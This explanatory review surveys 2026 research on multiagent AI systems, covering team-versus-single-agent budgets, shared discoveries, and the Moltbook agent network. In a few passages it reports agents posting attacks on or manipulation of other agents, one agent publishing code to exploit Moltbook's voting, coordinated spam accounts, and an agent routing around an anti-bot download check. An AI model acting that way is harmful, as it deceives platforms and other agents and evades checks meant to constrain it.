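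Better models are more successful at combining information scattered across a group of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also covers such groups. The most accurate group reached about 85%, still below a single agent with all the information, according to a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*.

People often want their own agents for practical reasons, even if one agent would do better. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose agents had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, giving each user an agent produced worse results than having one agent serve everyone. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped agents share the computing budget. Agents did better on the food order when they could not order until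 they had read their messages.

In these cases, a central agent can do well only if people are willing to tell it what they want and let it decide. Competing companies, or patients with private records, may be unwilling. If they are, the equal-budget comparison still measures how much worse separate agents do, but a single fully informed agent isn't available.

### Building on one another's discoveries

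The best evidence that communication itself can help comes from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave identical agents a shared workspace for recording results, failures and code. They assigned no roles and told each agent to try a different approach and to copy another's only if it was clearly better.

On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, five communicating copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five copies working separately solved 2.2%. Matching the team took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gains were concentrated in four games. The team solved one of these in 65% of attempts, although a single agent failed in all 64 of its attempts.

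Park and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a task needs two breakthroughs. Agent A would take two hours to find the first and six to find the second, while agent B would take six hours and then two. Working separately, each would need eight hours. If they share each breakthrough as soon as they find it, A finds the first after two hours and B finds the second two hours later, so they finish in four.

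But both agents worked for those four hours, so the team used eight hours in total, the same as one agent working alone. In the mathematical version of the model, one agent given k times as long has exactly the same chance of success as k agents who share every breakthrough. The model therefore explains why agents do better when they talk than when they work separately, but not why a team would do better than one agent given the team's whole budget.

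Experiments suggest that a team of agents can outperform a lone agent with the same total budget. On two games, Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times its usual number of moves, to match the total for a team of five. The team finished one game in 15% of attempts and the other in 65%, while the lone agent never finished the first and never got far in the second. The lone agent may have become stuck on its early ideas, like Cook's lone learners, or the long context may have hurt its performance. But Park and colleagues chose these games because communication had already helped there. When five agents had to share one agent's normal budget, they did worse than the lone agent.

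The advantage also appeared in longer research tasks. In a contest to pack irregular shapes into the smallest box, teams of three Sonnet agents reached a score of 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 lone agents with the same total hours. One agent suggested placing pieces where they touched as many others as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to use. A third improved it by counting contact with the walls of the box. The team needed both communication and a second agent able to implement the idea well.

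On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, two communicating agents solved 60.7% of tasks, compared with 62.4% for the better of two separate attempts. Park and colleagues think feedback explains why this result differs from those on the packing task and a game. The packing task scores each attempt, and the game shows when a player has completed a level, so agents can tell which discoveries are worth copying. Terminal-Bench often gives no reliable sign of progress until the end.

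Park's team also notes that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3. Talking helped a lot relative to what one Sonnet 4.6 could do, but a few months of progress in individual models helped much more. Better models might still gain from teams on harder problems. In a contest to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy, a team of four copies of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one of 1,957 bytes. The best agent working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

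### Teams of the newest models

Commercial products now let a lead agent create helpers. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested this feature with GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a software-building benchmark, running each model at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and their scores differed from a single agent's by a statistically significant amount only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. That fits the idea that part of a team's benefit comes from extra thinking, which a user can also get by raising one agent's effort.

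Larger teams can search more widely. In a test by Anthropic, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for software flaws and shared their findings on a forum. 冷眸 reports that they found 266 flaws with about 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 with about 6.5 million. The team appears to have used a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half its finds were outside the folders the separate agents were told to search. Within those folders, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the approaches complemented each other. Anthropic expects coordination to overtake separate searching as models improve, the opposite of what a simple reading of capability saturation would predict.

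However, stronger models may not cooperate better. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, attributes the drop to their social intelligence rather than their coding. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that capability did not predict cooperation among eight models, even when they were told to help and lost nothing by doing so. The gains from teams will shrink if models keep improving faster at tasks than at working together, but they could grow if developers train models specifically to cooperate.

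### Knowledge that outlasts the task

In most of these tests, agents don't keep what they learn from one task to the next. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested teams on dozens of financial questions, but nothing the agents worked out on one question carried over to the next. These tests therefore don't measure how well agents do when they save their discoveries in a shared store.

An equal-budget test on one task can miss savings on later tasks. Suppose a lone agent solves a task for $1, while a team spends $4 to find the same answer, along with a procedure that saves 20 cents on every later task of the same kind. The team spends $3 more on the first task, but if other agents can reuse the procedure, the savings cover that difference after 15 more tasks and continue with each task after that. A lone agent could also record a procedure for others, so the benefit comes from sharing the knowledge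 and not necessarily from having several agents discover it.

The redundancy proof also applies less well as copies of a model gain different experience. Copies have the same information when they receive the same question, but not after a month of different work. One may know which supplier delivers late and another which test gives false alarms. Agents from many owners, such as those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, arrive with different experience and could teach one another more.

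## Large open populations of agents

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote while people are supposed only to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and keeps the agent's personality and memory in text files. The software wakes each agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and the agent reads the site and decides whether to write anything. Meta agreed in March to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

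Researchers can use Moltbook to study whether collective intelligence appears by itself once enough agents can interact freely. They can't study this with designed teams, because the builders decide who talks to whom and about what.

### The Superminds Test

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, studied Moltbook when it had over two million registered agents. They say a group shows collective intelligence if

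g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i achieves alone on problem x, I is how the agents interact, and g is what the group achieves. The group has to beat its best member without a preset hierarchy or protocol.

Li and colleagues created accounts that looked like ordinary agents, posted tasks from them and left the other agents to respond. The tasks came in three tiers, each of which depends on the abilities in the tier below it:

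- Joint reasoning: solve one of the very difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam.
- Information synthesis: solve a school arithmetic problem whose facts are scattered over several comments. For example, a post asks how many points Ara scored in four years of basketball, one comment mentions that she plays 40 games a year, and another that she scores 21 points a game.
- Basic interaction: read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence.

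| Task | Posts | Posts with no comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Threads reached the right answer to 0.14% |
| Scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 12 attempts, 11 of them right |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 17 comments, 6 of them right |

Answering the same exam questions alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. The threads produced correct answers to three questions (0.14%), a score that mostly reflects how many questions the agents left unanswered.

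Only 35 exam questions drew any comments. The threads reached the right answer to three of them (8.6%), compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a fourth thread, one comment had the right answer but the discussion didn't settle on it. The gap between the threads and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, since that model got only three right when Li and colleagues ran the same 35 questions again. But the threads were well behind the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 15 right.

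A language model rated 76.5% of the comments on these questions as superficial or irrelevant, and 3.6% as containing correct reasoning. Many just offered praise or expressed interest. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as background reading. Three models did better with the comments, one did the same and five did worse. No model's score changed by more than four questions.

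Agents that tried the arithmetic problems nearly always solved them, so they could combine facts from several comments. There were only twelve attempts, and the agents chose which posts to answer, but the result suggests that the agents' ability did not limit the group's performance. Li and colleagues blame sparse and shallow interaction.

It is less clear how far the lack of replies to the exam questions reflects Moltbook as a whole. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, an average of nearly five comments per post. The exam questions drew about one comment for every 19 posts. Popular posts attract many of the comments, so a typical post may get few, but agents still seem to have ignored the exam questions more than most posts. Answering one uses the owner's tokens and earns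 nothing.

Li and colleagues checked the rest of the site and found that replies rarely drew further replies and were mostly generic, even on popular posts. That check did not cover how often posts get no comments.

### Institutions in five days

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Agents in the Wild* that governance, an economy and organised religion emerged within three to five days. They analysed 27,269 agents over the site's first nine days. Posts and comments mentioned governance about 100,000 times and the economy almost as often. A religion called Crustafarianism developed five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine that backing up an agent's files preserves its memory.

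These counts come from keyword searches, which pick up mentions of institutions whether or not the institutions exist. Crustafarianism had 51 subscribers. Zhang, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may also have been reproducing patterns from their training data, which includes many texts about religions and constitutions.

The same data contain little sign of lasting relationships. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back in only 4.1% of pairs. About 89% of comments responded directly to a post, and fewer than one in a thousand were two or more replies deep. Nearly half the communities that agents created were inactive within an hour. Almost 14% of the agents showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group, and the largest such operation posted one cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

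Social structure by itself is not evidence of collective intelligence either. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes 50 agents that had memories and personalities but no tasks, and that chose whom to contact. Such a group can form a lasting pattern of contacts without being able to solve any problem its members can't solve alone.

### People behind the agents

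Humans may have produced some of the most striking behaviour on Moltbook. The site claimed 1.5 million agents in its first days, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used OpenClaw's regular schedule to estimate how many agents were acting on their own.

For each agent, Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One whose gaps are one, one and ten hours has the same average but scores above 1, which suggests a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Ning Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1. The rest were unclear, and about 46,000 other agents had posted too little to classify.

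The estimate for autonomous agents is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time. If its choices are independent, it scores about 0.71 and is classified as unclear, although nobody is prompting it. An agent that posts more rarely scores closer to 1 but never above it, so selective posting doesn't explain the 54.8% that do score above 1. Some of those agents might run on computers that their owners often switch off.

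Ning Li was able to check the method because a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as would be expected if the owners of irregular agents were paying close attention. Ning Li also traced six viral phenomena to the agents that started them, none of which was clearly autonomous.

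*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents case studies of three agents whose timing rules out a person typing. Some of their writing was practical, such as a method for vetting skill files that they adapted from the chains of named sources Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet. Autonomous agents can therefore do more than repeat slogans, but the idea behind the method came from human culture, and three cases don't show how many other agents took it up.

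### Passing on know-how

Agents on open platforms sometimes build on each other's work. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) describes an agent that found a security flaw in a shared skill file and published a warning. Within 24 hours, another agent had built and shared a tool to check for the flaw, and others had suggested improvements. This is a short chain of cultural transmission with an improvement at each step.

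It is hard to tell how common such chains are. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracked how mentions of tools and capabilities spread between communities of agents, but did not measure whether an agent that read about a capability could then use it. A post about a tool might attract hundreds of replies from agents that never install it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent teaching another a skill in a private chat. An agent called Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers. The researchers asked it to teach Mira, an agent that used the same language model on a machine with different software. Doug sent Mira a command, but it produced only a tiny file because the paper's website had blocked the download with a test meant to keep out bots. Mira worked out the cause and found that its machine had no browser. Doug then suggested another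 address for the same paper, which worked, and explained how to install a browser.

Mira learned a new skill, which took both Doug's experience and its own troubleshooting. However, people had taught Doug the skill and prompted the lesson, so the case shows that agents can pass on know-how, but not that they do so unprompted.

### Good evidence, same choice

Even when information spreads, a group can use it badly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 16 agents that each had one job to run on either of two servers. One server failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the key test, nine jobs remained for the last round, when the recovered server could take six and the other could take two.

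The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a job that had succeeded on the recovered server. This helped some models a great deal. Groups using GPT-6.1 Sol completed 2.1 jobs on average without the record and 6.0 with it, out of a possible eight. With the record, all nine agents chose the recovered server, so three failed while the other server stood idle. Three of the other four models did the same or nearly the same, and the fifth sent too many jobs to the smaller server.

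The agents had the same information and couldn't see one another's choices, so they tended to make the same decision. If each had picked the recovered server with 74% probability, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents random numbers without saying what they were for.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
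| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers helped two models spread their jobs over both servers but had little effect on the other two. The experiment is small and artificial, but the problem could get worse in a large population of copies of a few models. When agents compete for a limited resource, a discovery that reaches all of them can lead them all to the same place.

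### Numbers without culture

People who think social learning matters more can reasonably reply to the Moltbook results that Moltbook is large but lacks most of what makes culture accumulate. In Henrich's model of human populations, for instance, size helps only because learners can find and copy the most skilled person. Moltbook's agents have no shared task, so there is no agreed way to judge which of them is the most skilled.

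It also has no reliable way of selecting good ideas. Agents can vote on posts, but the top post in the *Agents in the Wild* dataset had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset, and one agent had published code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. Posts that tried to attack or manipulate other agents scored six times as high on average as ordinary posts.

The site also has little lasting memory. Each agent has its own files, but there is no shared record of what the agents have worked out. Three-quarters of the agents that Ning Li first classified as autonomous later disappeared from the data.

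By contrast, Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared text store whose contents steadily decayed. The agents remembered nothing between turns, so information lasted only if they kept rewriting it. They developed ways of managing the store, and their texts stayed coherent for longer than any unattended entry could have survived. The study shows a tiny group maintaining a tradition, but not becoming more capable.

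*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, an open platform that has all three missing ingredients. It gives agents a common list of unsolved research problems, a program that checks each solution, a public ranking of the best ones, and a board for sharing partial results and failed approaches. Its design resembles a view of science, cited in Zhang and colleagues' paper on the Agora archive, in which researchers choose their own problems but coordinate through shared public knowledge.

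If every failure of a large population can be blamed on a missing institution, no result would count against the social view. Anyone making this reply therefore has to predict that populations with tasks, selection and memory will succeed, and the early evidence for this is mixed. The agents that Jha and colleagues studied built on one another's skill files, but when the models decided for themselves when to learn from others, the groups did no better than independent learners using the same number of tokens.

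Designed institutions also make it harder to decide what counts as collective intelligence. Li and colleagues count a success as collective intelligence only if nobody designed the interaction beforehand. EinsteinArena has a designed list of problems and an automatic checker, so a success there might not meet their definition. But human societies also rely on institutions that people set up, such as schools, journals and patent offices. Excluding such arrangements limits the question to whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously, which matters less for AI progress than whether it can be achieved.

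### What a proper test needs

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no existing system is a society of AI agents in the full sense. They require four properties:

- Individual objectives: each agent pursues its own or its user's goals, even when these conflict with the group's. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of software don't qualify.
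- Rules and governance: a shared structure determines what agents may do, what they can see and what happens when they break the rules.
- Autonomy: the agents make the decisions. Trading programs that carry out a fixed strategy are really a society of the firms that own them.
- Scale and complexity: many agents interact over a long period. A chatbot with a billion users fails this requirement because its copies don't influence one another.

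Moltbook is large, but Lee and colleagues say that its public posts don't reveal how far the agents decide for themselves or whether they have stable goals of their own. Ning Li tried to solve this problem using the timing of posts.

One proposal is to build societies of agents in which researchers can adjust each property, such as the range of actions open to an agent or how often the platform audits it. They could then change one property at a time and see what causes a behaviour. The properties also interact. Strict rules can leave agents with nothing to decide, while weak ones may produce no meaningful interaction, as on Moltbook.

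A population could have all four properties and still accumulate no knowledge, since none of them requires a lasting record or a way of choosing the best ideas. To settle the dispute over social learning, researchers would need to vary these two features as well, and vary the strength of the underlying model separately from the number of agents. They would also need to compare each population with a single agent given the same total number of tokens.

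Such a test is hard to build because rules that work in a small group can fail in a large one. Lee and colleagues give the example of taking turns to speak, which might work among a few agents but break down among thousands that learn to flood the channel before others can use it.
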